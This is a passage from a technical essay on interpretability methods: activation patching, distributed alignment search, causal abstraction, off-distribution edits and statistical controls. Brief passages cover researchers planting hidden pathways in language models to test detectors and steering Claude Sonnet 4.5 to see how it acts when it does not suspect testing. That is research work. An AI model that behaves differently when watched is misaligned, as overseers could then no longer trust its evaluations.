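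Grant and colleagues also tested how far three common methods move language models' internal states from natural ones. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions. Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces a state with the autoencoder's approximation of it. Distributed alignment search learns a subspace such that swapping its contents between runs changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. The researchers compared edited and natural states using the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between natural states and other natural states.

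The autoencoder result matters for anyone who edits dictionary entries, because reconstruction is supposed to leave the state unchanged. If a researcher changes one entry and passes on the rebuilt state, the reconstruction also alters the state, unless the researcher adds the reconstruction error back in. Grant and colleagues stress that these measurements do not show that conclusions drawn with the three methods are wrong.

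### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some unnatural states do not cause problems. If the next step multiplies the state h by weights W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v does not change the result, however unusual h + v is. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless. The output-null activity in the cursor experiments was of this kind. A divergence can also be harmless if the edit gives a number an unusual size but the right sign, and later layers use only the sign.

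A divergence is pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave unused. Their example is a small network that receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and adds up the outputs of three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

A positive total means class A. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). A researcher adds this difference to the two class-B states to turn them into class A:

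| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed. The first works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. The second works through unit 1, which also responds to a natural class-A state. Someone who checked only the outputs would count both edits as evidence about how the network recognises class A.

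An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context-dependent number that favours C. When this number is 0.8, none of the four natural states leads to C, but the first edited state does. Below 0.75, the edit gives A as intended, so tests in those contexts would not reveal the effect. Since nobody can test every context, they recommend trying several and reporting any divergence that affects later layers.

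### Training edits to stay natural

Distributed alignment search learns its edits, so its training can penalise unnatural results. For each edited state ĥ, Grant and colleagues compute a target h*, the average of natural states in which the variables have the values that the edit should produce. The penalty is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*),

where cos is the cosine similarity. They multiply it by a constant ε and add it to the usual training loss. In an experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε brought the edited states closer to natural ones without making the edits less successful.

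On a small artificial task with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Edits had the predicted result 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.7 percent for ordinary training. Edits learned this way also worked better on classes spaced differently from those in training. Across 30 training runs, the earth mover's distance accounted for 73 percent of the variation in how well edits worked on those classes.

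The evidence for better transfer comes only from these artificial tasks, and the penalty discourages harmless divergence as much as pernicious divergence. The penalty also requires natural examples with the right combination of values, which were so rare in the language-model experiment that the researchers had to generate suitable texts. They acknowledge that a smaller distance does not guarantee that every hidden pathway stays inactive.

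An edit can also fail when it lands exactly on its target, the average of natural states. In their own three-unit network, the average of the two natural class-A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are silent there, so the network does not assign that average to class A.

### A direction that works without carrying the concept

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that even a modest patch can activate a hidden pathway. Suppose part of a state consists of two numbers, (a, b). The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers don't use it. The second drives the output but is 0 on every ordinary input. Patching a alone therefore has no effect, and neither does patching b alone, because b is 0 in both runs.

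Now suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, from a run with a = −1 into a run with a = 1. The strengths along v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds −√2v, which is (−1, −1):

(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1).

Now b is −1, so the output changes. The patch has turned a difference in a, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in b, which does.

In the full example, a third number, c, does carry the concept, and the output is 2b + c. The ordinary states are (1, 0, 1) when the concept is present and (−1, 0, −1) when it is absent, with outputs 1 and −1. The diagonal patch changes the first state to (0, −1, 1), which gives 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1. This is the output for an absent concept, even though c is still 1.

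Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. Using distributed alignment search, the researchers learned a direction for the position signal that the name movers use. They learned one in the residual stream after layer 8 and another inside that layer's MLP, which had played no significant part in the original circuit. They measured how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100 percent removes the preference and more reverses it:

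| What they patched | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The ignored part of each direction is the part not read by the MLP's output weights or, in the residual stream, by the name movers. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when this part is removed, but the MLP direction does not. Replacing all of the MLP's activations even increases the model's confidence in the correct name slightly.

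An MLP can contain many misleading directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 small turns 3,072 internal numbers into 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 internal dimensions have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues replaced an MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction that worked, and its effect was even stronger.

Changing activations along similar directions in GPT-2 XL made the model give the wrong location for a landmark. This may explain why earlier researchers could rewrite a fact by editing layers that did not seem to store it.

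### Whether it is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, object to the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that removing the part of a direction that later layers ignore can also discredit a good direction. In the three-number example, c is supposed to be the real carrier. But the output, 2b + c, ignores any change along (0, −1, 2), because 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. Removing the ignored part from the direction of c leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that moves the output only from 1 to 0.6 instead of to −1. Natural states usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can easily include some of this variation.

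Wu and colleagues also think there is little in the MLP to explain. Patching along the MLP's direction switched the model's answer in only about 4 percent of cases, compared with about 70 percent for the residual stream. But a model's preference for the correct name over the alternative can halve without changing its answer, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point. Several components of a circuit often send the same signal, and three that each had an effect as large as that halving could together switch the answer. The experiments on facts are weaker, because the search trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and such a direction may amount to an instruction to give the other answer.

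Wu and colleagues seem right that the ignored part is a poor test of illusion. The three-number example may not involve an illusion. Patching c alone turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, −1), which is also a state the network never reaches, because a and c are always equal. Makelov and colleagues themselves show that the diagonal plays the role of c in rotated coordinates.

In a transformer, however, the boundaries between parts are less arbitrary, because the program computes the MLP separately from the attention heads. If replacing all of the MLP's activations with natural ones does not weaken the correct answer, the model probably doesn't ordinarily pass the signal through the MLP. Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP could contain two signals that cancel, but they find it implausible that every MLP between the two ends of a circuit does. Their strongest evidence is that a direction can work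 even in an MLP with random weights, which has learned nothing, so finding one in a trained MLP is not good evidence of learning.

### Keeping edits natural, or detecting when they are not

One precaution is to patch in only values from natural runs. This excludes zero ablation and exaggerated feature strengths, but not unnatural combinations of values. Replacing the whole state at every position also excludes unnatural combinations, but then the result is certain in advance, as it was in the example of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it.

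Researchers can also correct an edit so that the resulting activations look more like those the network produces by itself. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a diffusion model that learns the structure of recorded activations and can guide steering. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that steering along the curve on which natural states lie keeps a model's predictions closer to the target than steering in a straight line. A causal claim based on such an experiment has to name the corrected edit, because that is the edit the researchers tested.

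Changing the prompt instead of editing the network's internal state guarantees a natural state, but it usually changes many features at once. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes both the city and the US state, so the new answer doesn't reveal which change mattered. A prompt is also unlikely to reproduce a steered state exactly. Prompts are more useful for checking steering results. If adding a feature has the same effect as writing prompts that strengthen it, the steering result is more likely to reflect ordinary behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues found evidence of this sort in the correlation between steering with emotion vectors and preferences in unedited runs.

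A third approach is to make the edit and flag it if the result is too far from ordinary activations. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applies this to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If natural activations have average μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance of an edited activation a is

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)].

For a single number, D is how many standard deviations the number lies from the average. The software flags edits with D above 2. It labels a flagged edit pernicious if the edit's effect is at least 10 percent of the original difference between the scores of the better and worse answers, and harmless otherwise.

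Nadaf calls this a partial mitigation, and both thresholds are questionable. If natural activations follow a bell-shaped distribution in 4,096 dimensions, a typical one lies at a distance of about 64, so a fixed threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them unless the distance is first rescaled. The effect-size threshold is also unreliable, because a real cause can have a large effect too.

The choice of measure also matters. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edited activations in the model Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. But activations from different trials mostly had similarities of at least 0.997 to one another, so this result is weak evidence that the edited activations were normal. Edits at several token positions moved activations about equally far, but only those at one position affected the model's stated confidence. This comparison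 is more convincing because general disruption would not explain the difference, although a hidden pathway at that position still could.

### Planting hidden pathways to test the detectors

Detectors of edits that work through the wrong mechanism are hard to evaluate, because nobody knows which edits to an ordinary model do this. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an edit could activate them. For each successful edit, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and checked whether the edit still worked.

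Liu and Chen scored each detector by how often it ranked an edit that worked by the wrong route as more suspicious than a genuine success, so guessing would score 50 percent. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two detectors that measured distance from natural states scored between 21 and 46 percent, because edits that worked by the wrong route tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route often takes a larger one.

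A test that looks at later layers did better. It repeats the edited run while keeping each later MLP neuron within its range in natural runs that give the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. At least 82 percent disappeared when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination of their values was unusual, between 39 and 70 percent disappeared in the three larger models. This is the same problem as with the disc, where each coordinate was natural on its own.

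Training an intervention can make this problem worse. When distributed alignment search was run on models with out-of-range pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2 small, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. But when the search could not use the directions that carried the real signal, at least 92 percent of the remaining successes were false, even with the penalty.

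Planted pathways don't show how often hidden ones occur naturally. In unmodified models, the later-layer test found that at most 0.8 percent of successes with standard methods depended heavily on out-of-range activity. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. When the search had to avoid the main directions of variation, about 30 percent of its successes on a grammar task looked suspicious. The low rates with standard methods are good evidence that standard edits rarely push neurons out of range on such tasks. They are almost no evidence about unusual combinations, because the same test had caught at most 2.6 percent of the planted cases of that kind.

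### Claims that survive an unnatural state

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher claims. In a talk about their paper, Grant and colleagues distinguished finding "a" pathway that produces a behavior from finding "the" pathway that produces it. An edit that works through a hidden pathway can still support the claim to have found "a" pathway, because the network does contain a route from the edited state to the output.

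Interventions that produce unnatural states can also support claims about control. If subtracting a direction halves a model's false statements on a set of prompts, it does so whether or not the resulting states are natural, and a developer who only wants fewer false statements may not care how the edit works. But such a claim covers only the contexts tested, because the edit may have effects that appear only in other contexts.

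Claims about ordinary behaviour are less secure. For example, Anthropic's steering test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicates how the model would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested, but only to the extent that the edited states resemble the states it would then have in the respects that later layers use. Claims of necessity based on zero ablation have the same weakness.

To support the claim that the network normally uses this mechanism, researchers need edits that keep activations close to those in natural runs, both at the edited location and in later layers. On the Dallas prompt, they could set the California features to exactly the strengths they have on the Oakland prompt. They could then check whether the features that promote "Sacramento" become active as they do for Oakland, without unusual activity elsewhere.

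## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

The chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin is a small algorithm with one intermediate variable, the US state. Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm like this correctly describes a more detailed system, such as a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, so claims about its structure can meet the highest standard of falsification. Whether they do in practice depends on how freely researchers may match the network's states to the algorithm's variables.

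### Swapping a partial sum

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. If the network always gets the right total, it might compute a + b and then add c, or compute b + c and then add a. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish these two algorithms because both always give the same total.

An interchange intervention may show whether a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, by first computing a + b. The researcher picks a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6). Under this algorithm, the stored sum is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Replacing the 3 with 9 during the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. So if certain neurons store a + b, copying their activations from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12 instead of 6.

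That result would also occur if the same neurons stored b + c, because the swap would bring in 11, and 1 + 11 is also 12. With a source of (4, 5, 7), the network should output 12 if the neurons store a + b and 13 if they store b + c. Researchers therefore need many pairs of inputs to tell such hypotheses apart.

In general, let τ be the function that translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every edit i that has a counterpart τ(i) in the algorithm,

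τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x)).

On the left, the researcher edits the network and then translates the result. On the right, they translate first and then make the corresponding edit to the algorithm. Large networks rarely meet this condition perfectly, so researchers usually report the interchange-intervention accuracy. With n inputs, there are n² pairs of a base b and a source s, and

accuracy = (number of pairs for which N(b, s) = A(b, s)) / n²,

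where N(b, s) and A(b, s) are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs. If there are only two possible answers, guessing scores about 50 percent.

### Learning where a variable is

An algorithm's variable need not have neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that reports whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Rounded to two decimals, its hidden numbers are

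h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Suppose someone thinks that h₁ stores x₁. With a base of (0, 1) and a source of (1, 1), swapping x₁ should make both inputs 1 and change the answer to yes. But swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still no.

The weights have simply rotated the inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the state back makes x₁ and x₂ separate coordinates again, and swapping the first of these changes the answer to yes, as predicted. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation from examples:

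1. Choose a layer, a variable of the algorithm and the number of dimensions, k, that will represent it.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and record their states at that layer, h_b and h_s.
3. Multiply both states by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any distances.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base state with those of the source state, and rotate back. If P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the edited state is h* = Rᵀ[P R h_s + (I − P) R h_b].
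5. Run the remaining layers from h* and compare the output with y*, the algorithm's answer after the same swap.
6. Adjust R to reduce the loss −Σ log p(y* | h*), summed over many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and reports whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" are both true or both false. For an algorithm that stores whether each equality holds, the search reached 100 percent accuracy in the first layer, while the best alignment with whole neurons reached 73 percent. An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored about 50 percent, so the method did not confirm every hypothesis.

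Their second experiment shows that even a perfect score can be misleading. A language model judged whether one sentence entails another that differs by one word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". The search found a subspace that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" with 100 percent accuracy. Geiger and colleagues then trained another rotation to divide this subspace, and it split almost perfectly into one part for each word. The model had apparently stored the two words there without comparing them. The same check failed to split the equality network's variable, which is good evidence that this network had already made the comparison.

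The adder can match two algorithms perfectly without computing either one's partial sum separately. Suppose its state is just (a, b, c), and its last step adds all three at once. Swapping the strength along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 replaces a + b with its value from the source, so it always gives the total that the algorithm (a + b) + c predicts. Swapping along (0, 1, 1)/√2 likewise always gives the total that a + (b + c) predicts. To find out whether the network has already added a and b at some layer, a researcher can try to swap a there without swapping b.

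### Matching any algorithm to any network

Geiger and colleagues also applied their search to networks with random weights, which scored no better than chance on the equality task. The search failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They took the experiment as a sign that the method cannot construct new behaviour from random structure, but the higher accuracy in large networks suggests that it sometimes can.

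Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits researchers to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task, with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 percent. The proof makes five assumptions:

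- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all texts can.
- Different inputs always lead to different states, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely keeps all the information about its input, if one ignores rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail because some language models may be unable to rank certain tokens first, but this seems rare in practice.

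Suppose the network adds three whole numbers, a, b and c, each from 0 to 9, so there are 1,000 possible inputs. The proof uses a map that translates the network's state into new coordinates, one of which stands for a + b. Each coordinate is a code number that identifies the entire input. If nothing is swapped, translating the state into codes and back returns the original state, so the network still gives the right total.

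Swapping the coordinate for a + b from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) gives a mixture in which one coordinate has the code for the source and the others have the code for the base. No input produces this mixture, so the map can translate it back into any state that is not already in use. The proof uses a state that makes the network output 12. Such a state is always available, because each output comes from a whole region of states, and a list of inputs cannot use up a region.

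The same procedure works for a + (b + c), however the network adds, because the map contains the right answer for each of the 999,000 mixtures of two different inputs. The interpretation of the interventions is again circular, since the map defines "setting a + b" as whatever gives the predicted total. The procedure also makes extreme use of off-distribution states, because every mixture leads to one.

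Even an unrestricted map cannot recover information that the network has lost. Suppose the state is (a, b + c). The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both lead to the state (1, 5), but a + b is 3 for the first and 4 for the second. If the network computed a + b at that layer, using these inputs as sources should have different effects on the total. No map can produce different effects from identical states, so the claim is refuted. But if transformers keep nearly all the information about their inputs, such refutations will be rare for their full states.

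### Maps that succeed on untrained models

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be found, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as alignment maps. One task was completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or second person mentioned gives something away, and it outputs the other person's name. Each swap replaced half the dimensions in a middle layer.

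The flexible maps reached 100 percent accuracy on models of every size with random weights. These models had not learned anything, so they cannot have been carrying out the algorithm. The theorem does not cover this result, because it applies only to networks that solve the task. A perfect score on a random sample does not show that the network can do the task. If the base and the source are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing, so a network that gets the sentence wrong will still get it wrong, but a random sample contains few such pairs.

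Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, and even before it. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. This suggests that training put the variable into a form that a simple map can read and change. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear representations, but acknowledge that they cannot formally justify that view. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

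In another experiment, they knew the right answer because they had trained networks to use a particular algorithm. Let p, q and r each state whether a certain pair of inputs is equal. The task was to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", which is logically the same as "q and (p or r)". Algorithm A stores "p and q" and "q and r", while algorithm B stores "q" and "p or r". The approximate accuracies in the second layer were:

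| Algorithm trained into the network | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 100% | 100% |
| A | B | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| B | A | 65% | 100% |
| B | B | 100% | 100% |

Tests with linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, but tests with flexible maps did not distinguish the two algorithms. This seems to me the most useful of the experiments because it shows that a restricted test can give the correct answer, whereas the random models show only that a perfect score can be meaningless. However, the training had put each variable into its own group of neurons, which made it easy to find with a linear map, and ordinary training might not do that.

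### Rocks, walls and counterfactuals

Philosophers have long worried that a physical system can too easily count as carrying out a computation. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B, while a rock goes through four physical states, s₁ to s₄. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the rock carries out the computation. In 1990, John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure.

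David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an implementation must also behave correctly in situations that did not occur. The automaton would go to B whenever it was in A and would respond in a definite way to other inputs, but Putnam's translation covers only the four states that the rock actually went through. Chalmers found this requirement too weak by itself, because a system with the right outputs and an internal record of its inputs could meet it. He therefore also required the states of a computation to have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system.

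This reply may not work for networks, because interchange interventions test exactly the sort of counterfactual that Chalmers had in mind, and the theorem supplies a map that passes every test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) therefore describes the theorem as, in effect, an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, although Sutter and colleagues do not discuss the philosophical debate. The theorem's assumption that no layer loses information plays the role of the internal record of inputs.

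The theorem requires the network to solve the task, so it does not show that a network implements every computation, such as that a network that adds numbers also plays chess. The theorem is closer to another of Putnam's claims, that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs. If this were true of networks, looking inside a network could never tell us more about its algorithm than its behaviour does.

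Chalmers's requirement about parts can block this conclusion only if we restrict what counts as a part. After translation, each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinate, which seems to meet the requirement, although in the proof each coordinate encodes the whole input and corresponds to no particular part of the network. The theorem would not apply if only neurons counted as parts, but researchers had good reasons to stop treating neurons as the only possible units. I think a modified requirement still works, namely that the translation must not do the computing we attribute to the network. We would then have to decide how much computing a translation may do.

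### Counting the explanations of one small network

Restricting the translation to individual neurons does not guarantee a single answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough that nearly every possible explanation could be checked. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in many ways, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or "(a and not b) or (b and not a)".

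They first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is deleted. They then found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to label its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, or about 45,500 in total. In a separate search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose activations matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

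As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

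The explanations disagree less than these counts suggest. Adding an idle neuron to a circuit can produce a second valid circuit, and if a network copies a variable from one layer to the next, both locations are correct. Different labels can also describe the same quantity. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when one of them is, and 0.9 when both are. If activations above a threshold are read as 1 and the rest as 0, the neuron is an "or" gate with a threshold of 0.3 and an "and" gate with a threshold of 0.7. Its activation tracks how many inputs are 1, which each label describes only partially.

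Cases where a network perfectly matches two different algorithms are harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic answer that explanations need only help people predict and control the network. They also compare these cases to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. That comparison is reassuring only if both algorithms predict the same result for every edit and every input. XOR has only four basic inputs, so later tests are unlikely to reveal a difference. A language model will receive many untested prompts, and two such algorithms could make different predictions for some of them. The choice between them then matters more, but more experiments could also settle it.

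### Restricting the map

Researchers most often restrict the maps to linear ones. Linear maps can still be used to test a variable stored along a curve, such as the circle of weekdays, because swapping a two-dimensional subspace also swaps any curve inside it. The restriction rules out the lookup table in the proof, and tests with linear maps gave the right answer when Sutter and colleagues had trained the algorithm into the network. But if a network stores a variable in a form that no linear map can isolate, the test will reject a correct algorithm.

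Using linear maps in these tests can also lead researchers to accept an algorithm that the network doesn't carry out. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows in theory and in experiments that some linear maps link causally unrelated features so that they behave like the proposed variable. Combining a rotation with a further linear map increased this risk. For example, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

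For example, suppose the state is (g, n), where g represents gender and n represents number, and the verb depends only on n. A linear map can describe this state with the coordinates g and n − 5g. Swapping g from −1 to 1 while holding n − 5g fixed raises n by 10, which could easily change the verb. A rotation avoids this problem because it reads and changes a variable along the same direction, holding everything at right angles to it fixed. This is a good reason to prefer rotations to linear maps in general. Still, *Parasite Features* recommends trying more expressive maps on challenging tasks when simple methods fail, since networks may use complex representations.

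Another option is to allow any map but penalise complexity. Researchers who trained probes faced the same problem, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network does not use. They proposed limiting how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or choosing the probe with the shortest description. According to Sutter and colleagues, that debate was never resolved. No one knows how much extra accuracy should justify a given amount of extra complexity. It is easy to tell a rotation from a table of 999,000 answers, but harder to judge a map with a few layers, which could be reading out a curved feature or carrying out part of the task. Simplicity also failed to single out one explanation in the small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied.

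The third restriction is that the map must work on inputs it was not trained on. In the main experiment with Pythia, the test sentences were new but used names that had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, the flexible map was still perfect and a linear map did reasonably well. This is strong evidence that the flexible map had memorised names in the random model and found something more general in the trained one.

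Success on unseen inputs is not sufficient to show that a network carries out the algorithm. In the equality task, flexible maps scored over 80 percent on new random vectors even when the network's weights were random. A map that has learned the general rule for comparing vectors will work on new inputs whether or not the network compares them itself. Failure isn't conclusive either, because flexible maps sometimes showed no progress for thousands of training steps and then improved suddenly. Sutter and colleagues found no good alignment for one trained Pythia model, but they suspect that they had not trained that map well enough.

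Each of these restrictions guards against a different error, but none is enough alone. A simple map has little capacity to perform the task itself, and testing it on new inputs exposes memorisation. Researchers can also check that the edited state resembles an ordinary one. After the swap in the adder, a + b is 9 and c is 3, so the state should resemble the one the network reaches on the input (4, 5, 3). The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof would fail this check, because it is built to use states that no input produces.

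Recent work also suggests requiring more than that the network and the algorithm give the same results. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be more than one alignment map between a network and an algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under matching interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. To locate a variable, researchers also need to match it to a specific part of the network's state.

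New kinds of intervention can then test that match. Suppose an algorithm adds four numbers as ((a + b) + c) + d, and a researcher has located both a + b and a + b + c in a network. The researcher found each location by swapping that variable alone, and now keeps both locations fixed. With the base (1, 2, 3, 4) and the source (4, 5, 6, 7), replacing the base's a + b with the source's should change the final total from 10 to 16 and the stored value of a + b + c from 6 to 12. A map trained only to produce the right total could easily get the stored value wrong.

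## Controls, error estimates and stated assumptions

Suppose a researcher patches a feature into 100 prompts and the network's answer changes on 62 of them. Even if the edited states look like ordinary ones and rerunning the prompts gives the same 62 changes, the result can mislead. Any edit of that size might have changed as many answers. The researcher may have tried a thousand features and reported the best one, or happened to choose 100 unusually favourable prompts. The same method might also find an equally impressive feature in an untrained network.

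### A feature against random directions

To find out whether any edit would do, the researcher can patch random directions at the same layer on another 100 prompts. Suppose this changes 8 answers. The feature then beats an arbitrary direction by 62 − 8 = 54 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary with new prompts, is

√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.08 × 0.92/100) ≈ 0.056.

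Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95 percent interval of about 43 to 65 points.

The comparison is fair only if the random edits are as large as the feature's. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random direction typically captures about 1/√4,000, or 1.6 percent, of the length of the difference between two states. Patching along that direction would barely move the state, so the researcher should scale up the random edits until they move it as far as the feature's edit does. Even then, natural states hardly vary along most random directions, so other features from the same dictionary make a stricter control.

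The interval also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 100 prompts come from five sentence templates, each filled in with 20 names, and all the prompts from one template give similar results, the researcher effectively has five observations, and the true uncertainty is much larger.

### A thousand features and a dead salmon

A test at the 5 percent level gives a false positive in 5 percent of cases where there is no effect. Among 1,000 features that do nothing, about 50 will therefore pass. Testing those 50 again on new prompts leaves two or three.

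Selection also exaggerates the size of effects. Suppose each of 1,000 features changes 8 percent of answers on average, no more than a random direction does. If the researcher tests each one on 100 prompts, the highest-scoring feature will typically change about 18 answers by luck. On 100 new prompts, the same feature will change only about 8.

The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 features, each has to pass at 0.005 percent. A result of 62 against 8 would pass easily, but the researcher would still need fresh prompts to estimate the size of the effect. It is easy to undercount the tests, since trying 100 features at each of ten layers and five strengths makes 5,000 tests.

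Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe an example of this problem from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the scan whose signal significantly predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests.

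### Structure in networks that have learned nothing

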